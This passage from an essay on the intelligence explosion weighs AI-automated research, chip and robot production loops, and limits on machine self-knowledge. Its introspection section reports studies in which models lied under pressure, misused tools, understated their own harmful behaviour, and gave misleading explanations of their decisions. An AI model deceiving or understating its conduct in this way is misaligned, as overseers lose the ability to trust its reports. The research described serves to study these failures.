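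Greater efficiency alone can't drive an intelligence explosion, because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Tadepalli gives a formula for the resulting limit on output. With a typical value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, AI that could do half the tasks would raise a human team's output to at most about six times its original level, however many copies ran. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Greater capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed number of AI researchers would only be spread over more tasks. An explosion requires both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

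To estimate how quickly capability is growing, Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023, the horizons of leading models have doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli credits 46% of this growth to software and the rest to greater computing power. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. This calculation is speculative because those tasks may not resemble the work of an AI lab, and length is not the only thing that makes a task difficult for AI.

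The return on capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, while the return on efficiency is the 1.07 given in the table. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the chosen input ranges. The simulations also leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, so they don't answer the compute objection.

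The rate of efficiency progress may be the most useful thing to measure, because knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Cunningham and colleagues show how progress could also surge and then stall. Suppose that two processes each account for half of a lab's computing costs, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process became free, total efficiency would at most double. Progress also stalls when software nears its limit. A program that already uses chips at 50% of their potential can at most double in efficiency. For a while, an outside observer could easily mistake such a surge for the start of an explosion.

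### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, although most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell these systems. Google DeepMind reports that its AlphaEvolve system found algorithmic improvements that cut language models' training time by 1%. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

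Code is only part of research, so Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its overall research and development on models AI has automated. For its index, the company sorted this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals, without the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't check the figures.

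AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but many of those lines may have done little to improve the next model. In a survey reported in an Anthropic system card, the company's technical staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. METR's survey of technical workers, also self-reported, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

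Cunningham and colleagues use the higher figure to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling the computing power used for training has historically added about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms does the same. With r at 1, progress accelerates only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research effort, which means raising it by more than about 15% per point.

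When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold productivity gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, so the loop would fall well short of sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, in which case the shortfall would be larger.

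But this is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. For instance, if productivity had risen from two to four times its original level over the last four points, each would have raised it by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is probably increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but are likely approaching it. Their paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who have inside knowledge but also an interest in how powerful AI appears.

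AI's performance on research is mixed. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. An automated system also generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Yet GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most helpful where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less helpful in designing new kinds of model. AI might therefore get rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work, much as Reed predicts.

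None of these gains depended on a robot. Software already partly improves itself, so premise 1 can't be true if it means that a machine needs a body before it can help build a better machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own tools but not its weights, and these systems likewise improve only parts of a process that people still direct. Nobody has observed a self-sustaining explosion. The progress so far also doesn't show what the system in the strict test case would do, because the labs' staff and chips were both doubling or tripling each year while their software improved.

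An experiment inside a lab would test this most directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. AI systems could replace human researchers to keep the cost down. If teams with many more AI researchers but the same computing power made hardly any more progress, the compute objection would look strong. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

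## Chips, power and robots that build robots

If AI research needs ever larger experiments, as the compute objection holds, software can't keep improving quickly without more or better chips. AI could help supply these too, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides this hardware loop into two. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, as well as the factories and mines needed to make them.

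| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI labs | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Many months, to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | About 10^6 |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 10^5 on Earth |

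The last column gives the possible increase in effective compute, which counts a doubling of software efficiency as equal to a doubling of computing power. Each chance is for one loop alone and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

Delays also vary within a loop. A chip designer such as Nvidia can often send a new design into production at once. But ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, has to build each improved machine and install it in a factory before the machine can print anything. The delay is longer still if someone must first make new equipment for building ASML's machines.

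### Three types of explosion

Forethought uses these loops to define three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three.

Only a software explosion could run entirely on existing chips. An AI-technology explosion involves physical work, because hardware researchers have to test their ideas on real materials and factories have to make the new chips. But it doesn't require robots, because people can keep doing that work. A full-stack explosion includes robots by definition, because machines take over the physical labour as well as the thinking.

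Forethought thinks the loop with the longest delays, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to accelerate. If materials don't run out, twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, so doubling the input doubles the output even without new ideas. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate. In chip technology, AI would supply the thinking but not the equipment, so the return on research would be lower than the historical five doublings for each doubling of input, but Forethought still expects it to be high enough for progress to accelerate. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three.

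These percentages are rough judgements, but they are some evidence that hardware could help drive an intelligence explosion as well as slow it. If software improvement is too weak to sustain itself, better and more plentiful chips might sustain it, though more slowly.

When the hardware loops would start depends partly on how far the software loop goes. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software efficiency improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, so hardware growth is under way before software growth has visibly slowed. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold before slowing down, and hardware growth starts later and more gradually. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design accelerate only alongside chip production, and the explosion begins at about the pace of AI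 progress between 2020 and 2024.

The rapid scenario works only if better thinking greatly shortens physical work. Suppose planning and design take half the time needed to open a factory. If AI did both instantly, factories would open only twice as fast. A larger gain would require new construction methods, which AI might well invent, but somebody would have to test them on real buildings.

### The industrial explosion

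Forethought looks more closely at physical growth in *The Industrial Explosion*, which it calls a rough research note. An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical production as robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought expects it to have three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear phones with cameras and microphones so AI could watch them work and give advice. AI would also use the recordings to reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that better individual work would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving from desk jobs to manual work would double it again. It rounds the total to about tenfold.

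That estimate is based on the gap between average and outstanding performance. The best workers within a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. But a top firm may be more productive partly because it has better equipment, which advice can't provide. Forethought partly allows for this, but there is little evidence on how closely an ordinary firm could match a top one just by following instructions.

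In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would reproduce itself collectively, with each factory making parts for machines that the others use, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because most existing equipment suits human bodies. Later robots could have other shapes.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Forethought expects this stage because small things are faster to make. Bacteria, for instance, multiply much faster than large animals. This is the most speculative stage, since bacteria make only more bacteria, and nobody has built tiny machines that can make whatever a designer asks for.

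Forethought expects all this to start after the intelligence explosion, mainly because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. AI can learn office work from documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. AI research also involves a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy.

Forethought expects physical growth to be slower as well. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. Forethought estimates that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A company can also run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but making millions of robots would take years, even from a perfect design.

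### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought makes two estimates of how long a fully automated economy would take to double its stock of robots. The first compares American manufacturers' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. The buildings and equipment are worth about two years of output, so if factories produced nothing but more factories and machines, they could double in about two years. AI management might cut that to a year or less.

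The second method is based on humanoid robots that work day and night at twice the average worker's hourly output. Each would do about $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all. After allowing for this and for cheaper labour, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year, though it trusts this method less.

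Elsewhere the same note says "a few years", which seems a safer reading of such rough calculations. Real growth has been much slower. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, although people did most of the building.

The number of robots could double faster with practice. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before robots could multiply twice as fast. If it takes three doublings, a middle figure, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, 30 doublings would increase the number of robots about a billionfold in just under five years, instead of the 30 years it would take without any improvement.

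Forethought extends this calculation to 100 trillion humanoids, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power if they were as efficient as human bodies. By then, the doubling time would be a few hours on its middle assumption and less than a second on its most optimistic one. The second figure is absurd for any machine that has to fetch materials, so the extrapolation is a poor guide at that scale. Living things are a more realistic guide. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought also warns that its calculation covers only robots. If factories or power lines became cheaper more slowly than robots, they would limit overall growth.

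### Chips that people already make

An intelligence explosion could start long before any of these stages was complete, because an AI system's owners could send its chip designs to today's chip manufacturers. Premise 4 would then be true even if the AI had no body.

Good's argument requires only that each generation of machines designs a better one, and it doesn't specify who builds it. If people do the building, a critic could fairly say that the improvement comes from a system of people and machines, as Vinding argues about new machines in general. But relying on people is a problem for Good's argument only if they refuse to do the work, do it too slowly, or become too scarce.

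Refusal to cooperate could be effective because the chip industry is concentrated in a few countries. Besides the United States, Forethought names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as important to the supply of AI chips. If governments or companies in a few of these places stopped cooperating, both hardware loops could stall, while the software loop continued on existing chips. Robots wouldn't easily get around this, because people would first have to build enough of them to run a chip industry and put them under AI control, and people who refused to make chips could refuse to make robots too.

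A more ordinary difficulty is that factories take time to build. According to Forethought, a new one usually takes one to two years, though companies in a hurry have finished very ambitious ones in less than a year. In Chalmers's example, a hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, or about four years. If every generation had to wait two years for a new chip factory, it would take about 102 years. If only every tenth generation had to wait, it would take about 12.

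A data centre needs memory chips and electricity as well as processors, and the scarcest of them limits how much computing it can do. If a company tripled its processors but could get only 50% more electricity, it could run only 50% more of them at full power. Better chip design would relax that limit, because chips that do ten times as many calculations per unit of energy can do ten times the work without a new power station. Forethought thinks chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current approach. They could improve about a millionfold before approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary, irreversible step of computation can use.

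Human labour would become scarce only in a very large expansion. Forethought thinks chip production on Earth could grow by five orders of magnitude, and its tenfold gain from AI-directed labour accounts for one of them. Workers could also move into chipmaking from other industries, but their number is limited. Even if the whole supply chain employed only a million people, increasing production 100,000-fold would take ten billion workers, each ten times as productive. Expansion on that scale would require machines that replace human labour, although many could be fixed factory equipment rather than robots with recognisable bodies.

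### Robots in late 2026

The growth in industrial robots, both recent and forecast, doesn't look like the start of an industrial explosion. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that five million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. The federation forecasts that new installations will grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

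Most factory work still depends on people. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the world average at 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea, the most automated country, has roughly one for every nine. These machines are mainly programmable arms, which repeat a task very well but can't walk over to another machine and repair it.

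Humanoids might eventually do a wider range of jobs, but few are in use. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* gives the federation's first count of humanoid sales, about 7,000 in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Many of these did no productive work, because research institutions and companies had bought them to generate training data for AI. Carmakers were testing them in single- or double-digit numbers. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, so the count may soon be out of date. Shipments alone won't show how many humanoids are doing useful work, though.

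Makers of humanoids also have to compete with ordinary automation. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists speed, energy use and maintenance costs among the standards humanoids must meet, along with human-level dexterity if they are to fill gaps in the workforce. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* reports that Boston Dynamics has not yet deployed its Atlas robot on a large scale. It also cites Elon Musk's remark that nearly all the parts of Tesla's Optimus are new and have no existing supply chain. This seriously impedes rapid growth, because each new kind of part needs its own factory before anyone can make robots by the million. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between practical machines and the humanoids that make headlines.

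### Hands, muscles and data

Inference Magazine argues that more intelligence would not be enough to close this gap, partly because there is too little data for training robots. Language models learn from an enormous amount of existing text, while robots need records of physical attempts, which are slow and expensive to produce. Google once kept a room of robot arms practising around the clock, but later closed it. Simulation can help with planning and coarse movements, but is less promising for fine control of the fingers.

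The other reason is that robot hands are weak and insensitive. An average man can lift 20 kilograms with each hand, while the Shadow hand, which its makers call the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, can hold only 4 kilograms. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand has 17 sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, has 94. These numbers come second-hand from the publication *Construction Physics*. They also may not be directly comparable, because a manufacturer might count a pad with many measuring points as a single sensor. They are good evidence of a large difference but not of its exact size, and newer hands may do better.

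Researchers are working on both problems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds an electronic skin whose conductivity changes with the force on it. It also funds several kinds of artificial muscle to replace electric motors, which work poorly when they are very small. AI could help choose materials and place sensors. But simulations predict only imperfectly whether a skin will survive a month of heavy use, so people would still have to build prototypes and test them until they wear out.

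One reader of the article objected that AI wouldn't need new robotics research, because people can learn to operate a remote-controlled robot in hours and an AI system far more intelligent than people should do at least as well. This is a good answer to the shortage of data, since such a system could work out how to use whatever body it was given. But learning to control robots quickly wouldn't strengthen a robot hand's weak grip or increase the number of robots.

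The blogger Dynomight, also commenting on the article, suggests that people would at first build the factories and do the research, because there would be too few robots and they wouldn't be good enough. Better research would then lead to better robots, more energy and more computing power, and the cycle would speed up until it no longer needed people. Dynomight expects a substantial delay before that point, because factories and power plants take years to build. On this account, robots result from very capable AI, which doesn't need them at the start.

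### Robots that help to make robots

Some factories now use robots to help make robots. The Chinese company UBTech opened one for humanoids in Liuzhou in September 2026. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that robots there help with manufacturing, testing and storage, under digital systems built by Siemens. UBTech says the factory can produce 10,000 robots a year, or one every ten minutes.

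Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* points out that these are design targets and that the robots do not assemble one another from start to finish. UBTech's wheeled robots load, sort and carry parts. Human workers, robot arms and specialised machines still do much of the precise assembly. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws and goes through over four hours of tests.

So UBTech's robots help to build more robots but are far from doing it on their own. They also work only on the last stage of production. Batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings and sensors come from China's wider electronics and car industries. Even if robots took over all the assembly in Liuzhou, how fast their numbers grew would still depend on how fast those suppliers could expand.

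In the 2025 *Robot metabolism* experiment, by contrast, modular robots grew by taking up parts from others. This resembles how living things grow and repair themselves, which Beaulieu and Kriegman consider essential to embodiment. But somebody had already made the parts. A population that grows only this way can't add to its total stock of parts, so to multiply without outside supplies, robots would also have to make parts from raw materials. Even John von Neumann's theoretical self-reproducing machines assembled their copies from ready-made parts. For AI, advanced chips are the most important part and would probably also be the hardest to make.

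### To begin, to continue and to reach a given size

The software loop already partly works on existing chips, so an intelligence explosion can begin without new construction if the return on software research is high enough. If the return is too low, or if experiments have to keep growing, the explosion needs new hardware to continue. Existing industry can supply it, though better chips take months and new factories take years. People could find that too slow to call an explosion, but replacing human workers with robots would shorten only the part of the wait that human labour causes.

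The size of the explosion depends more on construction. Forethought measures the room for growth in jumps as large as the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software alone might provide about four more jumps, chip technology another two, and chip production two more. Production could provide about five instead of two if machines in space captured all the Sun's energy, but robots would presumably have to build those machines.

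Nobody knows how many such jumps separate human intelligence from something far above it. If four are enough, software could make them in an existing data centre. If six are needed, people would have to make better chips, and robots would be useful but not essential. The explosion would depend on an industrial expansion too large for human workers only if more than six were needed. By then, the machines directing that expansion would already be six jumps beyond the ones that started the explosion.

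## What a machine can learn by examining itself

More chips and more robots can't cause an intelligence explosion unless some machine can design a better machine. In *Design and the Singularity* (2012), Igor Aleksander argues that such a machine would need complete knowledge of itself. According to Chalmers, Aleksander also thinks it would need a complete cognitive psychology, meaning a full theory of how the mind works.

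Chalmers names three ways to do without complete self-knowledge. People could copy a brain's physical workings in a computer without understanding them, then experiment on the copy to learn how the brain works. Machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, and so might artificial evolution, in which a program varies designs and keeps the best.

Copying a brain would give only human-level intelligence, so going further might require some of the understanding that Aleksander asks for. Machine learning is a better reply to Aleksander, because AI companies have trained successive generations of language models without a complete theory of how any of them works, and coding agents have improved their own software by keeping the changes that raised their test scores.

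A better argument for premise 5 relies on a requirement much weaker than complete self-knowledge. To pick a promising change, a designer needs some idea of what limits the present design. A machine looking for its own weaknesses has to use the abilities that contain them, so it can miss them, just as a proofreader who believes "seperate" is correct will miss it on every reading.

In this version of the premise, a machine that understands itself poorly can still improve by trying changes blindly, but it improves more slowly. Suppose one change in a hundred helps and each takes a day to test. The machine will then need about 100 days for each improvement. If it understood itself well enough for one change in five to help, it would need about five days.

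How much a machine can know about itself depends on what it is trying to know. This could be its code, including its weights, or its present state, which is everything in its memory at a given moment. It could also be its future behaviour, or why it works, meaning which features of its design make it succeed or fail. "Know" here means only that the machine can give the right answer.

### Its code

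In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. He gave the machine a stored description of itself instead of having it inspect itself, because a running machine changes during an inspection and the inspection may disturb it. One part of the machine reads the description and builds a new machine from it, while another part copies the description and puts the copy into the new machine.

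Because the machine copies the description without interpreting it, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways, as instructions and as something to copy. Von Neumann's design also allows improvement, because any change to the description passes to all later generations, and the offspring can be more complicated than the parent. But the machine can't determine which changes would help.

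In the 1970s, the computer scientist Richard Laing designed theoretical machines that reproduce by self-inspection. An active part of the machine moves along a passive part and identifies its components one by one, which gives the machine the information it needs to build a copy. The passive part stays still during the inspection, so von Neumann's difficulty doesn't arise. Because the machine copies its current body, it could also pass on changes made since it was built. Laing's designs show that a machine can discover its own structure without a stored description, but the machine learns only what its parts are and how they are arranged.

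For software, the logician Stephen Kleene had already answered the question in 1938 with his recursion theorem. Take any procedure that a computer can carry out on the text of a program. Kleene proved that some program carries out that procedure on its own text. In symbols, for every computable function f there is a program p such that p(x) = f(p, x) for every input x. Printing is the simplest case. This program, in the language Python, prints exactly itself:

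```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The program's first line stores a template. The second prints the template, replacing the symbol %r with a quoted copy of the template. The program uses one piece of text both as instructions and as material to print, just as von Neumann's machine uses its description. Other programs of this kind can count their own letters or simulate themselves.

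A program can therefore have complete access to its own code. An AI system doesn't need Kleene's method for this, since it can read the file that contains its weights. But the two lines above can print themselves without the program or anyone else understanding how they work.

### Its present state

The physicist Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. His proof covers both classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change.

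Suppose, for example, that a system has three switches, and two of them serve as the observer's record of the whole system. The record has four possible settings and the system has eight, so some of the record's settings must each match more than one state of the system. Adding a switch to the record doesn't help, because it also adds a switch to the system.

Breuer's result applies only to an observer inside the system, and even there a machine can still learn a great deal about itself. A computer using only a tenth of its memory can save a complete record of that tenth in the rest. The computer would lack a complete record of its state while saving, but a designer would rarely need one.

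### Its future behaviour

Kleene's theorem helps to show why no program can predict the behaviour of every program. If one could, someone could write a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on that text to find out whether it will answer yes or no, and then gives the opposite answer. The predictor would be wrong about that program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs compute.

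These theorems apply to outside examiners as well as to self-inspection, so machines could not avoid these limits by studying one another. But the theorems rule out only a method that works for every program. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, and anyone with a copy can find its answer to a particular question by running it. An outsider could also predict the contrary program by running it, provided that the program had no access to the outsider's prediction.

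In 2008 David Wolpert, another physicist, proved a result that bears directly on machines studying one another. He defined an inference device as anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, such as a camera, a computer or a person. To infer another device's answers, a device must have one setting in which its answer always matches the other's and another in which its answer is always the opposite.

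If the settings of two devices can be chosen independently, at least one device can't infer the other. Otherwise, someone could set device A to give the same answer as B, and B to give the opposite answer to A. No pair of answers satisfies both conditions. A device can't infer its own answers either, because it would need a setting that made its answer the opposite of itself.

Wolpert's theorem therefore limits peer study as well as self-inspection. Both can still be useful, because the contradiction arises only if two devices must each be right about the other's answers in every combination of settings. Two machines could avoid it by taking turns, with one switched off while the other examines it.

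### Why it works

The strictest way to know why a machine works is to prove that it will do its job. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, depends on such proofs. It starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, goal and code. It can rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching now will serve its goal better than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better change later, so if the axioms are true, the machine never gains by delaying a change it has proved worthwhile.

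In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up*, his response to Chalmers, Schmidhuber argued that progress towards self-improving AI was already well beyond what many philosophers and futurists realised. But a Gödel machine, which changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help, can miss improvements. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so some helpful changes may have no proof, and the machine will never make them.

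Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in 2013, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a machine that acts only on proofs is designing a successor that does the same. It can't predict every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If both machines use the same axioms, T, the first has to prove in T that everything T proves is true.

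Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 implies that a consistent formal system T that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. According to the theorem, if T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. Let P be 0 = 1. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

A machine can give the guarantee for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation must be weaker than the last. If the first machine had 100 levels of strength and each successor lost one, the process would end after 100 generations. Samuel Alexander's result on machines that design machines involves a similar descent. The same theorem would apply to a second machine with the same axioms, so having machines study one another doesn't avoid the limit.

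Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed some partial solutions themselves. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, offers another by describing an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later judgements. More importantly, the obstacle affects only machines that require proof. A machine that relied on tests instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, could approve a successor at the risk of an occasional mistake.

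### Do language models know themselves?

The theorems set outer limits on self-knowledge, but we can't infer from them how much any real system has. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models' knowledge of their present state. As a network processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, leaving a pattern that represented bread. After telling the model that he might inject a thought, he added this pattern to its activations in a different conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

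At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have detected the injection by reading its own text. The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the injection.

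*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this works in models with public weights. Some parts of the network respond to the unusual activations and suppress other parts that would make the model answer no. Models lack this ability after their initial training on text and gain it in later training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. That training also seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed from one model the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

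Models seem to have no such access to their temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects their choice of words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which a model wrote a sentence and then judged what its temperature had been, while other models judged this from the prompt and the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than the others. If the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model that wrote it generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was.

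Early evidence on whether models can predict their own behaviour was encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 70B to answer questions about its own hypothetical answers, such as what the second character would be. They trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On sets of tasks that neither had seen in training, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

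Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by working out its answer internally and then reporting a property of that answer. That would explain why models could not predict features of their long answers, such as the name of a story's main character. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked if they were sure. Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

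Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested habits of this kind on a larger scale. They measured how often models gave in to pushback, misused tools or lied under pressure in different conditions, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between predicted and measured rates (1 is perfect, 0 is none) was 0.04 when the model was given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it was given the exact test questions.

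But the same models scored 0.28 when they were given the same questions and asked to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general". Given the same record of a model's past behaviour, another model also predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did, by 0.28 to 0.19. Larger, more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at this. Models also tended to report less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. In different tests, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behaviour.

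Models do better at explaining a decision they have just made. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient. Reading the first model's explanation cut their errors by between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. These explanations were more useful than those from outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside models were stronger.

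Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, though, meaning that they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Some of the apparent self-knowledge may come from similarity between models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what particular activation patterns in Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own patterns, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B, which is from a different developer. But the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. If these results are typical, a machine could examine another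 of the same family about as well as that one could examine itself.

In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), by contrast, a model explained its own current behaviour better than a second model trained to explain it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that models can do well on some standard tests of this kind without access to the internals of the model they describe.

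The most likely reading is that models have some access to what they are computing at the moment but little special knowledge of their habits. This supports premise 5 insofar as a machine can't rely on its own reports. But it doesn't have to, because, as Binder and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to know what a model would do in a situation can run it and see.

### Robots that watch themselves

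Robots can learn about their own bodies by observation too. Engineers in the 1960s gave the robot Shakey a ready-made model of itself. *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body* (Rao, 2022) describes a robot arm that built its own model. Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues placed five video cameras around the arm and had it try to touch a sphere. After about three hours of training, it had learned enough about its shape and movements to do this easily. The arm could make only four motions, whereas a human body can make hundreds.

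Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University later built a system that learned how a robot moves using only a short video from one ordinary camera. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* explains that three neural networks computed the robot's movements in three dimensions from the flat image. The system could also detect a change such as a bent arm and help the robot adjust its movements, although the researchers only simulated the damage.

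These robots learn what their bodies look like and how they move, but nothing about how their neural networks work. This knowledge could help a robot keep working after an accident, but it wouldn't help it design a more intelligent successor. The robots also learn by observing themselves from outside, through a camera separate from the moving arm. Josh Bongard, a roboticist who has worked with the team, thinks a robot could use the same methods to model other robots.

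### Examining a paused copy in the data centre

The AI system in the data-centre test case can examine itself from outside far more thoroughly than a robot with a camera can. It can copy itself, stop the copy at any point and study it with other programs. The copy would be easy to store, since a network with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

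| What the system wants to know | Limit on self-inspection | What a paused copy changes |
|---|---|---|
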